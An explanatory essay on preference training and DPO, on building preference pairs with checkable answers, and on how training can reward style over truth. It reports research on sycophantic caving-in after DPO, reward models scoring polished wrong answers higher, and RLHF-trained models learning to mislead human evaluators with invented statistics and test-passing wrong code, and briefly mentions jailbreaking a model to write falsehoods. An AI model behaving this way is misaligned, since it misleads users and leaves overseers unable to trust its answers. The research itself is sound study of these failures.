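# Mixing preference pairs with known answers into preference training to protect truthfulness

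## Preference training and pairs with known answers

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers take two responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model so that responses like the better one become more likely. A practical advantage of comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

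Preference pairs can be subjective or verifiable. Suppose someone applying for a job at a theatre asks a model for a cover letter sentence that mentions selling 48, 76 and 19 tickets on three nights and gives the total. If one response is warm and the other brisk, and both give the right total, 143, the pair is subjective. A person or another model has to judge which is better, and two raters could disagree without either being wrong. The pair is verifiable if the responses have the same wording but one gives the total as 143 and the other as 133, because adding the numbers shows which response is correct. Other pairs can be checked with an answer key, a fact check or, for computer code, a unit test, which runs the code and compares its output with the expected one.

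Real preference pairs seldom differ in only one way. Liu, Shi and Sun reprint a pair in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more courteous, but the label doesn't show which of those qualities led to the choice.

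Models now do much of the rating. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, uses GPT-4o to score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and treats the response with the highest mean as the preferred one. A response that scored 2 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three criteria (mean 4.25) would therefore be preferred to one that scored 4 on all four. These pairs are subjective even though truthfulness is one of the criteria, because the score is the judge's opinion.

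A mathematical prompt does not make a pair verifiable either. Of the 200,000 prompts in one preference set in *Olmo 3* (2025), a more recent open recipe, about 19,400 concern mathematics and 23,400 concern code. The winner in each pair is the response from the larger of two models, whether or not its answer is correct. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to compare each answer to a maths problem with the reference answer, then drew the winner from the correct responses and the loser from the incorrect ones.

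### From pairs to a reward

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score r, the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the probability, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

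Nobody observes r directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They train this model to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) over all pairs, where a is the winner and b the loser. This quantity is close to zero when the winner scores much higher than the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's.

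Liu, Shi and Sun show that in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Whatever the responses share cancels out. The formula treats both example pairs the same way, but only tone can gain weight from the pair with two correct totals, while only the total can gain weight from the pair with identical wording.

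### The objective and the DPO loss

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and q(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it. The divergence is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses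 like those it was fitted on, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also discourages the policy from producing only a few high-scoring responses.

The usual way to maximise this objective is reinforcement learning: sample responses, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, DPO, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. They start from the fact that the best policy under the objective has a known form:

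p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference r(a) − r(b), and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the probability that a beats b, in terms of quantities that the two language models supply directly. DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

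loss = −log sigmoid( β log(p(a)/q(a)) − β log(p(b)/q(b)) )

Here a is the preferred response and b the rejected one. Each ratio measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model, and β times the logarithm of that ratio is the response's implicit reward. With a small β, the policy has to move far from the reference model to express a given strength of preference. The sigmoid converts the difference between the two implicit rewards into the probability that a is preferred to b, and the logarithm makes the loss large when the implicit rewards strongly favor b.

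Each training step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The push is weighted by sigmoid(implicit reward of loser − implicit reward of winner), which is large when the policy ranks the loser above the winner. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half, whether it concerns a sum or the tone of a letter. The weight shrinks as the winner's implicit reward rises relative to the loser's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can fall even while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

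Even after perfect training, a model trained this way may still give the better response the lower probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a share s of raters prefers a to b, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by (s/(1 − s))^(1/β). With β at 0.1 and 70% of raters preferring a, the multiplier is about 4,800. That is enough to make a the more probable response if its reference odds were one to a thousand, but not if they were one to ten thousand. Every competent rater agrees on the answer to a sum, so s is 1, the multiplier is infinite, and the right total should always end up with the higher probability.

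In practice, most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs, and DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Part of the low accuracy is an artefact of length, because long responses have low probabilities and preferred responses tend to be long. Even with a correction for length on one data set, the models ranked only 53–54% of pairs correctly. Adding a verifiable pair to the training data therefore does not ensure that the model will favour the right answer.

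### Offline and on-policy training

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for offline training, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of pairs and nobody generates new responses once training has begun. In online training, the model keeps producing responses, and a rater or checker keeps ordering them. A separate distinction is where the responses come from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the responses come from the model's current state and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a stronger model or a human expert. Usage is a little looser for DPO, where *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. A developer can therefore generate a batch of on-policy pairs, freeze it and train offline, though the pairs become less representative of the model's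 current responses as training changes it.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the copy of the model that generated responses received the latest weights. It was updated after every training step in online training, every 10 or 100 steps in the in-between versions, and never in offline training. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, their starting model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) solved 47.4%. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, while the online and in-between versions all reached between 57% and 59%, so even occasional updates brought nearly the whole benefit. One plausible reason is that training against the current model's own wrong answers corrects mistakes it is prone to make, rather than another model's mistakes, which it may never have made.

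### Four senses of being right

A checked pair rewards a correct answer, which is not the same as rewarding truthfulness. At least four properties are relevant, and an answer key can check some of them much better than others.

| Property | Meaning | What an answer key can check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer to a set task is right | All of it, if the task has a key |
| Factuality | The claims in a response agree with the world | Only the claims whose truth somebody has already established |
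| Truthfulness | The model does not assert what it has reason to think false | Nothing by itself; the tester also needs evidence of what the model takes to be true |
| Calibration | Confidence matches the frequency of being right | Only answers with a stated confidence, and only over many questions |

The vocabulary is not settled. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. Truthfulness in the table is closer to their honesty, and closer still to their standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A model that repeats an error from its training text may therefore be truthful in the table's sense, even though its answer is false. An answer that a model makes up may also happen to be true,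 without being truthful in that sense.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked models about a fact in neutral terms, several times, and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they asked for a text that gave the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a press statement. They measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the correlation is little evidence about any one of them, but it is enough to show that honesty can't be inferred from a test score. It is an open question whether models have beliefs in any richer sense. *The Singapore Consensus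 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

An answer key that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty can harm calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, more than an abstention. A verifiable preference pair built on such a key would mark a lucky guess as better than an honest "I don't know".

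The remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to grade that too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave the model the usual point for a correct answer, then subtracted the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On HotpotQA questions, which require combining several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

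### Drift, and whether checked pairs can limit it

Preference training can unintentionally make a model less truthful, and this kind of unintended change is called drift. A recent case involves sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 wordings, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. Grading only the first answers would have missed this change, because they were all correct both before and after DPO.

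No pair in the training data showed a model caving in like this. But in half of the data, the preferred responses came from a model that caved in 22.5 times as often as the model that wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the rate of caving in was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, it was 0.6%. This kind of drift depends on the data. In the official Tülu 3 models, the same training stage slightly lowered the rate.

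Anchoring, the remedy at issue, means adding verifiable pairs to the subjective ones in order to limit drift. It has three main rivals:

- Rehearsal mixes earlier training data into later training so that the model keeps its old abilities.
- A KL penalty, like the one in the objective above, is a cost that grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from the reference model's.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate answers and rewards those that a checker accepts.

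It is unclear whether a minority of checked pairs can stop the majority from teaching style at the expense of truth. If one pair in ten has a checked answer, the other nine still reward whatever raters like, and at the start of training each of them carries the same weight as a checked pair. The checked pairs might still protect truthfulness if they teach the model something general about being correct that the subjective pairs leave open. Or the model might learn to add correctly when given a sum, but still put wrong totals in otherwise appealing cover letters.

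## How preference training comes to reward style over truth

Preference training can make a model less truthful if raters sometimes choose a wrong answer because it is better written or more agreeable, even if they don't like falsehoods. A reward fitted to their choices then gives higher scores to polished or agreeable answers, and optimisation makes such answers more common, including wrong ones. Any of these steps can fail to occur, which helps to explain why some preference data damage truthfulness and other data improve it.

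### From rater bias to a reward gap

One well-documented bias in human preference data is toward agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed such data and found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may find these responses kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions explain much of the bias, it should be strongest where people rate answers to their own prompts, but that is still a conjecture.

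Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that most raters share. If 60% of raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one, a million labels will only give a more precise estimate of that 60%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters under stress. They have no data on whether stress shifts preferences, but the statistical point applies to any bias in a consistent direction. Reward models add another problem because they reduce many qualities to one number. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that this number best preserves easily recognised traits, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

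Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible response either endorses or corrects it. The mean reward gap is the average reward of the endorsing responses minus that of the correcting ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives when this gap is positive in an idealised case, with unlimited data and a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly. The gap is positive exactly when the log odds that raters choose the endorsing response over the correcting one, averaged over all pairs with one of each, are positive.

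A few falsehoods that almost every rater rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, so counting which response wins more pairs can mispredict what the learned reward favours. Suppose raters favour endorsement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and favour correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds for endorsement are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction.

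### From the gap to changed behaviour

The next link is optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses β for optimisation pressure, so a large β drives the policy further from the reference model, whereas in the standard objective a large β holds it close. Below, k stands for this pressure and equals 1/β in the standard notation.

For a given prompt, the main result is:

change in endorsement rate = Cov(A, e^(kr)) / Z

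Here A is 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, r is the learned reward, and Z is the average of e^(kr). The covariance and the average are both over responses from the starting policy. The covariance is positive when endorsing responses have a higher average e^(kr) than correcting ones. Sycophancy therefore rises if endorsement and high reward already go together in the model's responses before preference training. The result follows from the formula for the best policy, which is also the starting point for deriving DPO.

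Suppose the starting model endorses the belief 20% of the time, and each endorsing response has a reward one point above each correcting response. With k at 1, the endorsement rate rises to 40%. With k at 3, it rises to 83%.

When optimisation is weak, the endorsement rate changes by approximately k × a × (1 − a) × the mean reward gap, where a is the starting rate. The mean-gap condition follows from this formula: weak optimisation increases sycophancy when endorsing responses have the higher average reward. A model that almost always corrects the user changes little, because a(1 − a) is close to zero.

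Under strong pressure, average rewards no longer reliably predict whether endorsement will rise or fall. Suppose that all corrections have a reward of 0, while 95% of endorsing responses have a reward of −1 and the most eloquent 5% have a reward of 5. Endorsing responses then average 0.7 below corrections, and at k = 0.1 endorsement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. At k = 1 it rises to 66%, because the most eloquent endorsements now make up the majority of responses.

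The same theorem holds for any trait, so A can also mark wrong answers. The effect of rewarding only polish on the error rate therefore depends on what the starting model tends to write. The reward raises the error rate if the starting model's polished answers are wrong more often than its plain ones, lowers it if they are wrong less often, and leaves it unchanged if both are wrong equally often.

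To measure how often real rewards favour endorsement, the paper's experiment had a model write 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user also stated a mistaken belief. Public reward models then scored the responses. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts. The next test generated N new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

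The paper also proposes a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/k) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative,

where m₁ is the average of e^(kr) over endorsing responses and m₀ the average over correcting ones. In the first example λ is exactly one point, and the endorsement rate returns to 20%. The penalty stops training from making matters worse, but leaves whatever sycophancy the model began with. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the corrected one is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced.

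This analysis is theoretical, and the paper has no experiment testing whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Using the minimal penalty would also require a detector that recognises even implicit endorsement, and a way of knowing which of the users' beliefs are false, which is much the same as having an answer key.

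### Reward models tested on style against correctness

Besides agreement, a reward can favour style over truth. To test for this, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, took a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt and had GPT-4o produce plainer versions of each. Every response then existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are style-matched pairs, labelled "normal". In the three "easy" pairs, the correct response is more elaborate. The three "hard" pairs are truth-against-style pairs, in which the incorrect response is more elaborate.

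The reward model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 89.0% of the easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on hard pairs was only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so it usually gave the polished wrong solution the higher score. Another reward model barely penalised a factual error in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, scoring the correct version, which mentioned superposition, 4.48 and a version with "entanglement" instead 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version's score to 4.66.

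Scoring correctness separately did not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but in maths and code its correctness scores for right and wrong responses largely overlapped. The bias can also favour plain responses over polished ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also among the top 20, ranked 57.5% of easy pairs correctly and 69.4% of hard ones, which suggests a bias of this kind.

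These scores are two years old and are weak evidence about today's best reward models, but the test is still in use. *RightDiff* (2026) evaluates new reward models on it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which is about removing biases from reward models, treats a high easy score combined with a low hard score as a sign that a model relies on length or formatting.

Such tests also have weaknesses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models make naturally than with errors inserted on request. RM-Bench's chat errors were inserted, while its maths and code errors come from ordinary failed attempts, so the poor maths and code results may be more realistic. Style can also corrupt the labels. The first RewardBench labelled the more popular model's response as the better one in some of its chat items, with a manual check of the ranking. *Auditing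 LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an item that would mark a reward model wrong for preferring a clean rewrite of a garbled sentence to a wordy correction that introduced new errors.

A reward model's bad score on RM-Bench also doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with it will be bad. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' scores and the performance of policies trained with those models, but they had only four reward models, and the result wasn't statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

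### Style features inside small models

Researchers can also look for the influence of style inside the policy. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as flattery or list formatting. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter that could change the model only by turning such features up or down. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The training pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback, a preference set, in which a reward model's ratings replaced the original ones from GPT-4.

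They then switched off the adapter's control over one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, switching off control of style features (punctuation, Markdown, lists) raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while doing the same for what they call alignment features (honesty, safety, ethics) raised it only to 2.63. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. Retraining the adapter without style features improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger.

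The result fits the rest of the chain, but it is not strong evidence. Both models are small, the adapter worked at a single layer, and a language model's grouping of the features matched human labels only moderately well. Worse, the adapter damaged the models. The larger one's score on school maths problems fell from 75.7% to zero, and much of its writing became incoherent. Ordinary SimPO training, without the adapter, left the larger model's maths score at 77.8%, though it cut the smaller model's from 53.5% to 4.4%. So the adapter may have learned something different from what ordinary training teaches, at least in the larger model.

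### Evaluators misled by wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the best-known attempt to follow the chain through to human judgement, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY data set, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a model fitted either to people's judgements of such arguments or to general chat preferences. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems, and was rewarded for passing the two easiest unit tests. This imitated how people in a pilot study had used a couple of simple tests to check programs.

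The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged responses from before and after training without knowing which were which. A false positive is a wrong response that an evaluator accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
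|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness, so the increases in false positives, 24.1 points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, came from the models becoming more convincing. After training, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes contained invented statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so the increases were not due to less effort.

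Later work seriously limits what we can conclude from this. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models were never given the story, so they could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The policy was given only the beginning of the story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. On APPS, the code truncated roughly a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

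Chandna and colleagues then reran only one of the three settings, the one with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model that could fit it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors would be.

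The original experiment is still informative about the extreme case where neither the policy nor the reward has access to the truth, so training can only improve persuasiveness. Some subjective pairs come close to this, such as those where a rater has a minute to judge a claim that would take an hour to check. But we can't use the size of the effect to estimate how large it would be in ordinary preference training, and Wen and colleagues found far less misleading output when they rewarded correctness directly.

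### Preference data that raised truthfulness

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO on 14 sets of preference pairs and tested each resulting model on a broad range of tasks. Truthfulness and instruction-following improved most, by more than eight points with the best data. Twelve of the 14 sets raised the truthfulness score. Factual knowledge, measured with a multiple-choice exam, stayed within a point of its starting score.

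| Preference data | How the data set picks the winner | Pairs | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 56.6 |
| PRM800k | Correct maths solution beats an incorrect one | 6,949 | 54.7 |
| StackExchange, reduced | Votes on posted answers | 60,908 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Users choose between two models | 34,269 | 56.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 158,530 | 65.6 |
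| StackExchange | Votes on posted answers | 500,000 | 67.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Average of GPT-4's ratings of several qualities | 60,908 | 69.3 |

The set with the lowest score, PRM800k, is the one made of verifiable pairs. Training on it improved reasoning by about two points and lowered truthfulness by about the same amount. The set is tiny, and on a test of about 800 questions a drop that small could be chance, but the result gives no evidence that learning to prefer correct maths makes a model more truthful in general. The experiment used these pairs on their own, so it doesn't show what they do in a mixture.

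The TruthfulQA score is the share of responses that trained classifiers judged both truthful and informative. A model can therefore score higher by dodging fewer questions, even if its misconceptions remain. The test also includes no user pushback, so TruthfulQA scores and sycophancy can rise together.

Drift depends on the data because the model learns whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates truthfulness and honesty alongside helpfulness, so a false claim usually lowers a response's rating. In the Olmo 3 pairs that Blank and colleagues examined, many preferred responses came from a model prone to caving in, and the trained model caved in more often too. Bias in the ratings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the StackExchange pairs improved truthfulness by nearly 11 points when Ivison and colleagues used all of them and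 not at all when they used an eighth.

The training method and the starting model also affect truthfulness. With the same pairs, PPO, a reinforcement learning method that optimises against a separate reward model, scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness than DPO on average, although it scored 2.2 points higher with the UltraFeedback pairs. In the comparison by Ferrao and colleagues, full SimPO training raised the smaller Gemma model's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 61.4, but the public SimPO version of the larger model scored 59.4, down from 61.0. The covariance result allows for such reversals because it depends on the responses each model was already likely to write.

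## How pairs with known answers are made

To make verifiable pairs, developers usually have a model attempt the same problem many times, then use an answer key or a set of tests to sort the attempts into right and wrong. They rarely write both responses by hand.

### From a maths problem to a pair

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *V-STaR*. They took school maths problems with known answers and short programming tasks with tests, and had a language model write 16 solutions to each. A maths solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one, and a program if it passed every test. They then paired each problem's correct solutions with its incorrect ones, so a problem with 6 correct and 10 incorrect solutions could give up to 60 pairs.

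In one of their problems, Andy walks 50 metres from home to school, returns home and then goes to the market, covering 140 metres in all. How far is the market from his home?

- **Winner:** the walk to school and back takes 2 × 50 = 100 metres, which leaves 140 − 100 = 40 metres.
- **Loser:** the walk to school takes 50 metres, which leaves 140 − 50 = 90 metres.

The checker uses only the final numbers, 40 and 90. These two solutions happen to be similar in length and tone, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

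Hosseini and colleagues used DPO on such pairs to train a model that ranks solutions. Picking the top-ranked of 64 candidates improved maths accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods. But when the ranking model wrote solutions itself, its accuracy began to fall within about 2,000 training updates. Learning to tell right answers from wrong ones does not ensure that a model writes more right ones. This is consistent with the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards.

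Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained the policy itself, randomly drew one correct and one incorrect response for each prompt. Their checker recognised equivalent answers such as 2/4 and 0.5. Before sampling, they removed proofs from their source, NuminaMath, because answer matching can't easily check them. They also removed multiple-choice questions, which reward picking an option without useful reasoning, and synthetic problems, whose answer keys may be wrong. That left about 261,000 problems.

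A prompt yields no pair if its samples are all right or all wrong, so it is skipped. This happened to roughly half of the NuminaMath prompts. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n independent samples are all right or all wrong is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 samples, this is close to zero at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99.

The pairs therefore come mostly from problems that the model sometimes gets right. This is efficient for teaching maths but less suited to protecting truthfulness. Blank and colleagues measured whether the model gave in to objections on questions it already answered correctly, and this procedure would probably skip most of those questions. A developer could still get pairs from them by adding the user's objection to the prompt, because the model then gives in on some attempts and holds firm on others.

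### What each check can certify

| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the key | Whether the reasoning is sound and the key is right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Multiple choice | The chosen option is the one in the key | Whether the model knew the answer or guessed |
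| Claims checked against evidence | The retrieved evidence supports the claims | Whether the evidence is right, and what the response omits |
| Deliberate corruption | The loser departs from a correct original | Whether the change made it false, and whether a model would make that error unprompted |

Answer matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used maths checkers. More than 99% of the responses they accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct responses on average, and fewer on harder problems. The problem can be much worse outside maths. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, and lists and free text caused the most misses.

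Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold cut measured success rates by up to 28.9%.

Multiple choice adds the problem of lucky guesses. If a model knows nothing about an open-ended question, all its samples will probably be wrong, and the prompt yields no pair. If it guesses at random among four options, 16 samples have a 99% chance of including both a right and a wrong answer. Training on the resulting pair would reward the guess and any reasoning the model invented to support it.

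Long answers seldom have an answer key, but a checker can split them into claims and compare each with evidence. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries of hospital stays, using a method called VERI-DPO. One model wrote eight summaries from each excerpt of a patient's records. Another model labelled every claim in them as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. Only about 29% of the claims it most confidently labelled "contradicted" actually were, though that is well above the 8% rate among all claims.

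Because single labels were unreliable, VERI-DPO compares totals. It keeps a pair only if one summary scores clearly better overall. In the pairs it kept, the winners averaged 0.5 claims labelled as contradicted, compared with 4.8 for the losers. The two summaries must also contain similar numbers of claims, since otherwise a summary could win by being vague. Of 2,160 prompts, 1,513 produced a pair.

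After DPO on these pairs, the share of claims that GPT-4o judged to be contradicted fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. Liu, Ni and colleagues then trained several versions three times each to see which parts of the method mattered. The full method averaged 7.4% contradicted claims, while training on pairs with randomly assigned winners averaged 10.2%, so most of the gain came from the labels. A version without the controls on claim count and repetition averaged 8.6%, produced fewer supported claims and repeated itself five times as much as the full method.

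A developer can also start with a correct response and have a model put an error into it. For some of the wrong answers in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had to jailbreak the model, meaning they used prompts that got around its refusal to write falsehoods. This method works for any subject where a correct text is available, and it can leave the style almost unchanged. But someone has to confirm that the altered response is false, because changing a word doesn't always change the truth of a sentence. Artificial errors may also have recognisable features, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) instead takes 32 responses per prompt from one model and uses the mistakes that occur naturally.

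### Why the origin of the responses matters

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that taking the winners from the most accurate writer available can make the trained model less accurate. In a pilot study, they trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies and measured the results with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that Wikipedia supports.

Lin and colleagues built two sets of pairs. For the first, the model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people. They compared all 45 possible pairs for each person, made the biography with the higher FActScore the winner and discarded ties. For the second, the same model wrote the winners with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt and the losers without them. They tested the trained models on biographies of 183 other people.

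| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B before fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| The same model with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
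| DPO with retrieval-aided winners | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-aided biographies were much more accurate, yet DPO with these as winners produced by far the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in those biographies that the model hadn't already learned. Training the model to write such biographies without the retrieved passages may encourage it to state details it hasn't learned, which it then gets wrong. The model's own biographies contain few such facts.

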